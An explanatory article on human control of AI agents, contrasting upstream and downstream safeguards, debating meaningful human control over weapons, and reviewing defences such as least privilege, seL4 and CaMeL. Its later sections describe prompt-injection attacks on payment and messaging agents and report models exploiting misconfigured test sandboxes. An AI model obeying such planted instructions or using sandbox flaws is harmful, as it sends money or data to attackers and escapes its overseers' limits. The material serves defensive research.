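# Keeping humans in control of AI: safeguards built in beforehand and measures taken once a system acts

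## What are upstream and downstream measures?

People who deploy artificial intelligence (AI) use upstream and downstream measures to try to keep control of what it does. An upstream measure is a limit or influence that people set before the system chooses a particular action, such as a permission, a spending cap or safety training. A downstream measure is a response to a particular action that the system has proposed or taken, such as approving or blocking the action, shutting the system down, reversing what it did or reviewing it later.

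The distinction matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools over many steps. A bad answer usually does harm through a person who relies on it, but an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has read it. Manheim and Homewood observe in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that policymakers rely on human control and oversight almost everywhere, from the EU's AI Act to the OECD's principles. A common claim is that upstream and downstream measures together keep human control meaningful, so that people's reasons shape what the system does and some person can understand it and answer for it. Testing that claim requires telling the two kinds of measure apart, which is harder than the definitions suggest.

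Suppose a firm uses a software agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them against orders and instructs the bank. It makes 100,000 payments a year, or about 400 every working day. The firm has capped what the agent can spend and restricted it to a list of approved payees. When a payment looks odd, the payment software holds it until a clerk approves it. The clerk also has a stop button that halts all payments, and an auditor reviews completed payments once a month.

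The cap and the payee list are upstream, while the held payment, the stop button and the audit are downstream. Whether any other measure is upstream or downstream depends on how it relates to a particular action, such as a payment to a timber merchant. The measure is upstream if people fixed it before the agent chose that payment, and downstream if it responds to that payment.

Whether a measure is upstream or downstream depends on when it applies relative to a single action, not on when the firm switched the agent on. Some downstream measures can still prevent a loss. A held payment has not left the bank, so the clerk can still stop it, whereas the auditor can only discover the loss and perhaps get the money back.

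### Hard cases

An output filter is a program that inspects what an AI system produces and blocks some of it. By the rule, the firm's filter is downstream because it does nothing until the agent proposes a payment, and what it then does depends on that payment. This is true even if the firm's engineers wrote the filter a year before the agent made its first payment.

The same reasoning complicates the spending cap. The firm could enforce the cap by never keeping more than the permitted sum in the agent's account, so that no payment needs inspecting. It could also install a program that reads every proposed payment and rejects any that exceed the cap. The limit is upstream either way, because people set it in advance and it is the same for every payment. The program is a downstream measure that enforces this upstream limit. The rule classifies measures by what they do in relation to an action,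 so a single product may combine both kinds.

Manheim and Homewood would rather class filters as upstream measures. They argue that an outside constraint on a system's output is best understood as part of one larger system, which makes it a strategy people settled in advance. Their example is an automated production line with human quality control at the end. A manager can describe it as two parts, a machine and a person who checks its work, or as one system that includes the person. They leave it to the manager to choose a description and document it, and they think the choice affects how people run the line in practice.

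Judging by the single action avoids that choice, but it requires knowing when the agent has decided on an action. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. In that reasoning, the payment agent might consider paying an unlisted supplier and then drop the idea. No downstream measure has then operated, because the agent proposed nothing, and the training that led it to drop the idea is upstream. A separate program that reads the reasoning and halts the agent at the first mention of the unlisted supplier is a borderline case, because it responds to a particular piece of reasoning before there is any action. It is closer to the filter than to the cap, because whether it halts the agent depends on what the agent is doing at that moment.

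Engineers install an off switch upstream, and the clerk presses it downstream. Under the EU's 2023 machinery regulation, a machine that moves on its own must, where relevant, have a function that lets a remote supervisor stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless that function is active, so being able to stop it downstream is an upstream condition for its movement. For remote-controlled machines, the regulation also requires an automatic stop when no validation signal arrives within a set time, so the downstream response doesn't depend on a person acting. The payment firm could copy both ideas by letting the agent pay only while the clerk's console is connected. The agent's disposition to accept being stopped, which researchers call corrigibility, is separate from the switch. It comes from training, so it is also upstream.

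A redesign after an accident can be both a downstream and an upstream measure. Suppose a fraudster emails the firm in a supplier's name with new bank details, and the agent pays him. The firm recovers what it can, then takes away the agent's ability to accept changed bank details. This redesign is a downstream response to the fraudulent payment and an upstream limit on every later one. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on making AI systems behave as people intend, builds its whole account around a similar loop, in which evaluation and monitoring of a system lead to revised requirements for its next round of training.

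Modern AI systems can change very quickly after launch. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, point out that people steer systems built on large general-purpose models through written instructions while the systems are running, that users retrain the models for their own purposes, and that providers push regular updates. On Monday a clerk might tell a payment agent to leave a disputed invoice alone, and on Wednesday the vendor might replace the underlying model. Both changes are upstream of every payment that follows. This is clear when measures are sorted by whether they come before or after a single action, whereas sorting by launch date would class both as late interventions.

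### Rival vocabularies

Researchers have several other ways of dividing the same ground, and their terms do not translate neatly into one another.

Manheim and Homewood separate control from oversight. They start from the literature on company boards, where one definition of control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means watching others' work without doing it oneself. Applied to AI, the distinction depends on timing and level. Control covers operational and technical work done before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one.

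Under Manheim and Homewood's definitions, the clerk who approves a held payment exercises control, because her decision comes in real time and determines whether the payment goes through. Specialists who attack the agent before launch to find its weaknesses (red-teaming) exercise oversight, although they finish before the first real payment. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight meant to prevent failures has no effect without control, since somebody must act on what the testers find. Their distinction is not perfectly sharp, because they also describe a person who monitors a running system and steps in as providing "active oversight". In more ordinary usage, human oversight means people monitoring a system and intervening when needed, and it is one part of human control.

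The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, a grid for autonomous weapons that Tsamados and colleagues reproduce, divides measures more finely. Its columns are the periods before, during and after deployment. Its rows are a technical layer, a socio-technical layer where people and machine interact, and a governance layer of institutions. In the firm's case, the spending cap belongs in the technical layer before deployment, the clerk's approval in the socio-technical layer during it, and a board inquiry into a bad year in the governance layer afterwards. Unlike the sorting rule, the grid also covers who holds the control. The original grid has no named entry for governance during deployment, where an institution would watch the system as it runs, and Tsamados and colleagues suggest continuous auditing as a candidate. The columns fit a weapon well, because its deployment is short and has a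 clear beginning, but are less suited to a payment agent that runs all year.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, distinguish between forward and backward alignment. For Ji and colleagues, forward alignment means training a system to meet certain requirements. Backward alignment means gathering evidence on whether the system meets them, and setting and enforcing rules around it. Backward work goes on before, during and after training, so the two are not separated by time. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make roughly the same division. Forward alignment covers training and design, and backward alignment covers the monitoring, testing and governance that limit harm even if a system is imperfectly aligned. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses the terms differently.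 In that paper, forward alignment happens before deployment, and backward alignment changes the parameters of a trained model during or after deployment.

The table below applies these definitions to five measures the firm could take. Some entries are judgement calls, especially the spending cap's entry in the last column.

| Measure | Sorting rule | Manheim and Homewood | Period in the grid | Dung and Mai |
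|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Upstream | Control | Before | Forward |
| Spending cap | Upstream | Control | Before | Backward, since it limits harm whatever the training achieved |
| Red-teaming before launch | Upstream, through the changes it leads to | Oversight | Before | Backward |
| Clerk's approval of a held payment | Downstream | Control | During | Backward |
| Monthly audit | Downstream | Oversight | After | Backward |

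The last column puts the cap in the same class as the audit. The split between forward and backward alignment mostly separates changing what the system is disposed to do from everything people arrange around it. This distinction is useful, but anyone who equates "forward" with "upstream" will misclassify every permission and spending limit.

The words "upstream" and "downstream" are the most likely source of confusion, because *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses them differently. In that paper, upstream safety is work on a general-purpose model regardless of its application, such as testing whether it can help someone build a weapon. Downstream safety is the older engineering practice of assessing a system in its context of use. The paper's example is a humanoid robot, which needs limits on its force when it handles frail people in a care home, but in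 a factory most needs a way for maintenance staff to disable its autonomy before they start work. By the paper's definitions, the payment firm's spending cap is downstream because the firm sets it for one particular use, while a filter that the model's developer builds for all customers is upstream. Under the sorting rule, the cap is upstream and the filter is downstream.

### The origin in safety engineering

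The preference for early measures is much older than AI. Safety engineers have long preferred removing a hazard to guarding against it, and guarding against it to warning people about it. An early official version of this ranking appears in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977). Designers were to eliminate hazards "from the first". Where they could not, they were to choose a design that controlled the hazard, then add protective devices, then add devices that detect a dangerous condition and sound a warning, and finally use procedures and training.

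The order reflects how likely each kind of measure is to fail. In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), an international standard for machine designers, inherently safe design is the first and most important step because a feature of the machine itself is likely to keep working. Even well-designed guards may fail or people may get round them, and users may not follow instructions. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) illustrates this with a turkey fryer, a pot of hot oil on a three-legged stand that tips over when someone bumps it. The manual tells owners to keep children and pets away, but a fourth leg or shorter legs would do more to prevent accidents.

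This hierarchy ranks measures by how much safety depends on somebody doing the right thing at the right moment, which is different from whether they are upstream or downstream. Removing a hazard and fitting a fixed guard are both upstream, but warnings can be either. The warning in the fryer's manual is there before anyone lights the burner, while an alarm responds to a particular event. In the payment firm, keeping the agent out of the payroll account removes a hazard, the payee list guards against one, and an alert on the clerk's screen is a warning.

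The order also doesn't require anyone to choose the safest design regardless of its drawbacks. Car seats that recline almost flat are dangerous in a moving car, because the shoulder belt no longer touches the passenger's chest. Laughery and Wogalter think limiting the recline appears feasible, yet manufacturers print a warning in the manual, partly because they believe customers want the feature. The firm faces a similar trade-off, since the agent can no longer pay any supplier the firm removes from its list. Laughery and Wogalter also think designers should combine the measures in the hierarchy, using guards and warnings to complement a safer design and never to replace it. A power station with a fence around it, for example, still needs a sign on the fence. The firm could rule out wrong payments by design only if the agent made no payments at all. Engineers call the risk that remains after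 the design measures residual risk, and the filter, the clerk and the auditor have to deal with it.

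## When does a person's control count as meaningful?

Giving a clerk an approval button does not guarantee that she controls anything, and people can control a machine that nobody is watching.

A car's fuel injector sprays fuel into the engine many times a second. Nobody watches it, and the driver couldn't adjust an individual spray. People still control it, because engineers who understand the injector have limited how much fuel it can deliver, and within those limits it responds to the driver's foot on the accelerator. Suppose the payment firm requires a clerk to approve every payment, about 400 a day. Her screen shows a supplier's name, an amount and an "approve" button. She can't see the invoice or the order, so she can't tell a good payment from a bad one. She approves them all, and reviewing each one gives her no control over the payments.

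The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a philosophical theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argued that being "in the loop" is not enough, since an operator may influence only the less important parts of a process, or may press a button by reflex when a light comes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators often have to decide quickly and with incomplete information.

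### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls her action if the process that led to it can respond to strong reasons for acting differently and is her own. Someone acting out of a phobia fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count machines as part of the process through which people act, which gives them two conditions for meaningful control.

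They call the first condition tracking. The system, including its human operators, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. One image classifier correctly distinguished wolves from huskies in new pictures, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The payment agent could have the same fault. Suppose it pays any invoice that uses a supplier's usual template, and no fraudster has copied a template yet. Every payment so far has been correct, but the firm's reason for paying is that the goods arrived, and the agent would pay even if they hadn't.

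*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts classic control theory, which concentrates on the causal link between a controller and a system, with tracking, which concerns whether the system's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons. The injector can therefore meet the tracking condition without anyone intervening.

The definition leaves open whose reasons count. They may be a designer's or a legislator's, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules even when its driver has her own interpretation of them. For AI agents, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates proximal reasons, which are close to the action, from distal ones, which are further back, and warns that a system can track the proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track the distal ones. If the clerk tells the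 agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday, it might do so with money the firm needs for wages.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for it. She needn't be there at the critical moment. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

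Control can fail even if the people involved have all the required understanding between them. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both parts of the condition by understanding the weapon and accepting responsibility for its use, which leaves a responsibility gap. The payment firm would have the same gap if the vendor's engineers knew that the agent misreads credit notes but the finance director, who answers for losses, did not.

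Designers can achieve much of tracking by making a system more responsive and by simplifying its surroundings. Separate lanes would spare a self-driving car from dealing with cyclists, just as the firm's payee list spares the agent from judging unknown payees. But if a listed supplier becomes a fraud risk, someone still has to find out and tell the agent. For tracing, the firm can train people and assign responsibility in advance, but those people have to update their understanding when the vendor replaces the model.

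A system can meet both conditions without being good. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, and she is then clearly to blame.

### Four properties for engineers

The requirement to "respond to moral reasons" is hard to turn into a specification. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties that engineers can work towards, and illustrated them with automated cars and software that scores job interviews.

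Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask designers to state where a system may operate, in moral as well as technical terms. Car engineers already define the conditions in which automation can drive, such as certain roads and weather. Moral terms cover what the system should do, as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be. Designers can enforce some boundaries in advance, for instance by confining a drone to a geographical area. Moral boundaries remain blurred, so people must still judge when a departure is justified.

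People and machines also need compatible assumptions about the task, each other's limits and who is in charge. A car becomes dangerous if its driver believes the automation is in control while the automation operates as if she were. Good interfaces and training can prevent some mismatches, but both the person and the machine have to update these assumptions as circumstances change.

A person should have authority over whatever she is responsible for, and the ability to use that authority. Like the clerk with 400 payments, a manager who merely signs off on the software's hiring recommendations has final authority but lacks the ability to use it. Designers can give people authority, information and time, but the manager still has to assess the candidates herself, and drivers who rarely drive may lose the skill to take over.

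The last property is an explicit link between the system's actions and people's decisions. People who make morally significant decisions should know at the time that they are responsible for them, and investigators should later be able to find the decisions behind any outcome. The firm can set up a log for this purpose beforehand, but tracing an outcome still requires someone to read it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but don't think they are sufficient together. They drew up the list through structured brainstorming across several disciplines, so it is best read as informed design advice, not as a validated test.

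### What an effective overseer needs

The four properties describe a whole system of people and machines. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) instead ask what a particular overseer needs to reduce risk. Their four conditions are causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The table applies them to the clerk.

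| Condition | What it means for the clerk | What the firm can supply beforehand | What depends on her at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Her rejection really stops a payment | A hold and a stop button that work | Acting before the money leaves |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a bad payment and what to do about it | Invoices and orders on screen, training, fewer payments to review | Examining the payment in front of her |
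| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out | Enough time, sensible shifts, work that isn't too dull | Staying attentive |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent bad payments | Motivating work, no conflicting targets | Being willing to make the effort |

Options that have no effect, such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections that nobody in the workplace acts on, do not give an overseer causal power. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". Lacking a real choice may also affect how overseers see themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a real choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash.

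Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. Intentions matter because a clerk working with a fraudster could have the other three and use them to let the fraudster's invoices through.

Good intentions are the hardest condition to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. Incentives can backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to explain herself may make an overseer more careful, but if she has to file a report whenever she overrules the system, she may stop overruling it.

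They add that their definition can apply to other roles in building and running an AI system. An engineer who sets a spending cap might therefore have enough power and knowledge to control the agent before it acts. If so, it is unclear whether anyone has to be able to intervene afterwards.

### A weapon that nobody can recall

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can guide or stop it after launch. Such a weapon is a good test of what counts as meaningful control, because people must make all their decisions about it before launch.

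Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, launch it at night when civilian vehicles are unlikely to be out, require several sensors to agree before it fires, and have it deactivate itself after an hour. Each limit narrows what the weapon can do. If she wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, the weapon carries out her decision when it hits them. Wood points out that soldiers cannot recall a thrown grenade or an artillery shell either, and few would say they have no control over those weapons.

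Wood's argument depends on a commander who acts in good faith and understands the weapon, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also accepts that a controlled weapon may hit the wrong target. He thinks software that recommends targets for a person to approve can be worse for control, because people may defer to it, like the clerk who approves everything, and stop using their own judgement.

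Wood also thinks tracking demands too much. In his example, a smart thermostat keeps an office comfortable for its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although a visiting colleague may fall ill in the cold. The thermostat can't respond to that moral reason, yet Wood says the owner still controls it and has simply neglected his duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the owner and the thermostat together respond to the reason if he remembers the visitor when he sets the temperature. That reply fails if he can set it only in the morning and learns of the visit at noon. It fails for the same reason with a weapon that can't be recalled, if something important changes after launch.

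Others, including Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, want a human judgement on each attack. The philosopher Peter Asaro would require an operator to decide on every attack close to the time it happens. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) proposes prohibiting weapons that nobody supervises but allowing some that a person can override. Wood calls the demand for control over individual attacks a ban in disguise, which would also cover missile defences that have to react without waiting for a person.

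Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. They agree that a person can control a weapon from far away through decisions made long before it acts, but they doubt that commanders can currently judge everything they need to, including how the weapon will behave in a particular place and whether an enemy could tamper with it. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* likewise says that limits set by commanders can matter more than last-minute intervention, but warns that commanders rarely fully know how a system will perform or how its surroundings may change.

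Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject a single rule for all weapons. They want people to catch a weapon's mistakes, to be answerable for crimes, and to ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about life and death. They adapt a scale of five levels, from most to least human control:

1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
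2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve them.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after planning and activation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require one of the first two levels unless states agree on an exception. Level 4 might be acceptable for defences against incoming missiles, and level 3 for targets that people chose during planning. They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful control unless limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of targets can be reliably traced to a person. A salvo fired at a specific line of tanks meets that standard. Israel's Harpy NG, which can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours, worries them more because the enemy may move a radar next to a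 school in that time. They would not exempt Britain's Brimstone missile when it searches for its own targets inside a "kill box" drawn by an operator, though they call it a borderline case.

Amoroso and Tamburrini agree with Wood that sufficiently narrow limits can preserve control, but they disagree about how narrow the limits must be and who may judge this. Wood relies on a competent commander, while Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on exceptions in advance.

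Whether a commander's control is meaningful depends largely on how long her information about the target area stays accurate. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's condition that a commander controls an outcome if it would follow from her order in all relevantly similar situations and would not occur without the order. She can be fairly confident of meeting this condition when a weapon operates for one hour over an empty desert, but much less confident when it operates for nine hours over a town. Control exercised beforehand can therefore be meaningful on its own when conditions are predictable for as long as the weapon is active. This doesn't answer the separate objection that a person should make each decision to kill, however predictable the weapon is.

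### Is "meaningful" too vague, or the wrong requirement?

Critics complain that nobody can tell whether a system meets the standard. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law writing for the Modern War Institute, notes that experts haven't agreed on a threshold. She also criticizes Article 36's original three elements: adequate information, a positive human action to start an attack, and accountability. She argues that the law of war already requires the information, that requiring a positive action gives up much of the advantage of autonomy, and that accountability comes too late to affect what the weapon does.

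Sterz and colleagues reply that some vagueness is deliberate, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing university admissions require different powers and knowledge. They say effectiveness is a matter of degree but leave open how much is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini come closer to a testable standard by writing if-then rules. One rule, most of which an inspector could check, requires people to supervise and be able to override any weapon that only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting.

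Researchers can also measure parts of meaningful control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares objective measures of how drivers interact with partly automated cars with the drivers' own sense of control. Both measures are needed because a driver may feel in control when she isn't. The payment firm could slip false invoices into the clerk's queue, count how many she catches and check whether her rejections stop the payments. This would test much of her causal power and epistemic access, but it couldn't settle whose reasons the agent ought to follow, which is a moral question.

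Another objection is that human control is the wrong requirement. Trabucco observes that the law of armed conflict requires weapons to comply with rules such as the ban on targeting civilians, but does not explicitly require human control. If a machine complied more reliably than a person, requiring human control could lead to more deaths.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give two reasons for keeping people involved anyway. The first is that machines make different mistakes from people. Image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, so a machine that does better on average may still make errors that a person would easily catch. The second is that compensation from a state cannot replace the criminal responsibility of individuals, which requires someone who had enough knowledge and control to be guilty. The first reason weakens as machines improve and holds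 only if the person would really catch the error. The second doesn't depend on the error rate, but it supports control by someone who can fairly answer for the outcome, and that person need not be the system's operator.

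## What can be settled before a system acts, and how well does it hold?

The clerk cannot examine 400 payments a day, so the firm has good reason to settle as much as it can before the agent opens an invoice. The firm can limit what the agent is able to do, for instance by denying it access to the payroll account. The company that trained the agent's model can also shape what the agent tends to do.

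An access limit holds whatever the model decides, if the software enforcing it works and the limit is set in the right place. Training changes how often a model chooses badly, and testers can estimate that rate only from the situations they think to try.

### Limits on what a system can do

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job needs. The principle allows for the possibility that someone will mislead an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes between what harmful text can reach an agent and what the agent can reach afterwards, such as tools, data and passwords. The limits in the table all concern what the agent can reach.

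| Limit | What it guarantees | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent cannot use a tool that nobody gave it | Someone knows in advance which tools the job needs | The job's own tools are enough to do harm |
| Sandbox | The agent's actions stay inside a closed computing environment | The walls have no flaw and the settings are right | Someone leaves a connection open, or a permitted connection carries data out |
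| Spending cap | Losses stay below a fixed sum | The cap covers the total as well as each payment | Many small payments each pass |
| Approved payee list | Money goes only to listed accounts | The entries are correct and the agent cannot change them | A fraudster gets his account onto the list |
| Restricted operating conditions | The agent works only in conditions that people have tested | Someone can define those conditions and notice when they end | A new kind of fraud fits the definition, though nobody tested it |

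Small differences in how the firm words a payment limit can have large effects. A cap of $5,000 on each payment still lets the agent send $2 million a day in 400 payments. A cap on the daily total limits the loss, but it also blocks legitimate payments on a busy day.

Manheim and Homewood think limits like these can work without human oversight only if designers have formally described every relevant system and scenario, as they routinely do for a fuel injector. They consider it impossible to design controls that limit a system's failures if the context changes or if nobody has bounded what the system may do. The payment agent falls somewhere in between, because its tools are few and familiar but anyone can send it an invoice.

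Few useful agents can work in a completely closed sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, a manipulated agent can still send out confidential data in a plausible-looking message. People also misconfigure sandboxes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company, which develops the Claude models, had relied largely on the configuration of its test environments to contain models with reduced safeguards, until one of its outside evaluators left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic then searched the records of its recent internal tests and found various misconfigurations that models had used, though no model had compromised a system outside the sandbox. It now asks evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to break out first, ideally inside a second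 sandbox.

Least privilege has been tested more precisely. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents that handles a small firm's supplier payments. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment, and an agent can use a tool only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that grants the right to use that tool. The seL4 kernel, the small core of the operating system, refuses any call made without one. The agent that reads supplier email can call only the inbox, so a fraudster who emails it a demand for money cannot get a payment through that agent alone. One agent can approve payments and a different one can make them.

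The main threat to such a team is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. To measure it, Alhindi used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks such as paying a bill in a simulated world and plants an attacker's instructions in the data. Alhindi ran a single agent through 249 attacked cases three times. The agent carried out the attacker's goal 48% of the time when it had access to every function, and 7% of the time when it had access only to the functions each task needed. The model saw the same list of functions in both set-ups, so the difference came from its access. The kernel refused all 2,095 of its attempts to call a function it did not have access to.

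The restriction may have made the system somewhat less useful. On tasks with no attack, the completion rate fell from 68% to 58%, partly because the model sometimes tried to use a function that the task didn't strictly require. Alhindi found that the drop was not statistically significant, but with only 37 such tasks, the test could easily have missed a real loss.

Alhindi also replaced the model with a hostile script, to imitate an attacker who fully controls the agent. With full access, the script achieved the attacker's goal in 248 of the 249 cases. With restricted access, the kernel blocked 181 of those, and the 67 that got through used only functions the task needed. When the attacker merely fooled the model, about half of the successful attacks called the payment function with the attacker as payee. Restricting access to functions doesn't prevent this, because an agent that is allowed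 to pay bills can also pay the wrong person. The payment firm's agent has this weakness, since it needs its payment function every working day. The restrictions were also a best case, because Alhindi copied them from the benchmark's own solution to each task.

Safeguards for single agents can also fail when agents pass text to each other. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", no single agent should combine all three of exposure to untrusted text, access to private data and the power to change things or send them outside the system. Every agent in Alhindi's payment team kept the rule, but the team broke it, because text from an email could pass between agents to one that could act. Alhindi sent the team a genuine-looking invoice from a supplier's usual address, with a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in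 7 that agent changed the details. No money went to the wrong account in those runs, but the next payment to that supplier would have.

Alhindi found the weakness by analysing the list of permissions before running the team, then removed it by replacing the email agent with a simple program that passed on only the invoice number, the order number, the total and the supplier's name. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent. This repair suits invoices because the team needs only a few fixed fields from them. It wouldn't suit an agent that summarises customer complaints, because that agent must read the whole text.

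### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property in every case the property covers, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried. The seL4 kernel, at about 10,000 lines of code, is small enough to verify this way. Computer-checked proofs show that its code does what its specification requires, and that a program running on it can read and change only what the program's capabilities (access permissions) allow. These results hold however clever the program is, which makes them attractive for limiting AI systems that may become much more capable.

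The proofs hold for particular configurations. They assume that the hardware works and that the machine started up correctly, and they do not cover leaks through the timing of operations. The proofs do not apply to Alhindi's prototype because it is a test build on simulated hardware and its set-up software has not been fully verified. The fall from 48% to 7% is therefore an experimental result, which the kernel's proofs do not guarantee.

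A larger gap lies between the proven property and what the firm wants. An approval agent with the correct permissions can approve a false invoice without violating any property proven for seL4. To catch the false invoice, software would have to check where the payment details came from.

### Keeping untrusted text from triggering actions

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is an agent architecture that tracks where each piece of information came from. Suppose the finance director asks the payment agent to pay this month's invoice from the timber merchant, and a fraudster has hidden an instruction in the invoice to send the money to him instead. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe the design, it would handle the request like this:

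1. A planning model reads the director's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. It never sees the invoice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and labels the contents with their source.
3. A separate, quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount and the account number. It has no tools, so it cannot act on the hidden instruction.
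4. The interpreter stores the two values with labels recording that they came from the invoice.
5. Before it calls the payment tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might refuse any payment whose account number came out of an email.

The hidden instruction can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote it before anything read the invoice. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return a false account number, or determine which of the program's existing branches runs. Only the policy can stop a false account number from being used, so someone has to write a good policy. The design also assumes that the director's request is trustworthy. If she pastes a supplier's email into it, the planning model treats the email as part of her request.

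Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models in a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, and the rate ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to 0% for the newer GPT-5.5. When every agent ran CaMeL, the average fell to 0.2%.

All the remaining successful attacks had the same cause. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent treats the message it receives as its user's instruction. If the message contains text from a website or a database, the second agent trusts that text too. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. The summary included a planted database entry, which led the agent that sends messages to also email the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill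 and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with one untrusted source has this weakness.

The successor design, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for anything that came from a tool. The receiving agent's planning model can't read the second channel, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models.

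Both versions complete fewer tasks, because the planning model has to write its program without first seeing the data. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance and other professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. The restriction seems to affect stronger models less.

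These figures are for CaMeL without the policies in step five, which Peters-Gill and colleagues left out. A firm worried about false account numbers needs those policies, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Dung and Mai call such a loss a "safety tax" and point out that a larger one creates a stronger incentive to proceed without the safeguard, so a firm whose agent suddenly completes half as many tasks may well switch the policies off.

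Small models do much worse with CaMeL. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with its policies on 15 models with downloadable weights, most of them small enough to run on a firm's own machines. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, against 2,322 with no defence. But when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, and one model failed to produce a working program 68% of the time. CaMeL also processed more than three times as much text per task, which raises the running cost. The cost can rise even more for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an agent's models wrote about 35 times as much text with CaMeL as without.

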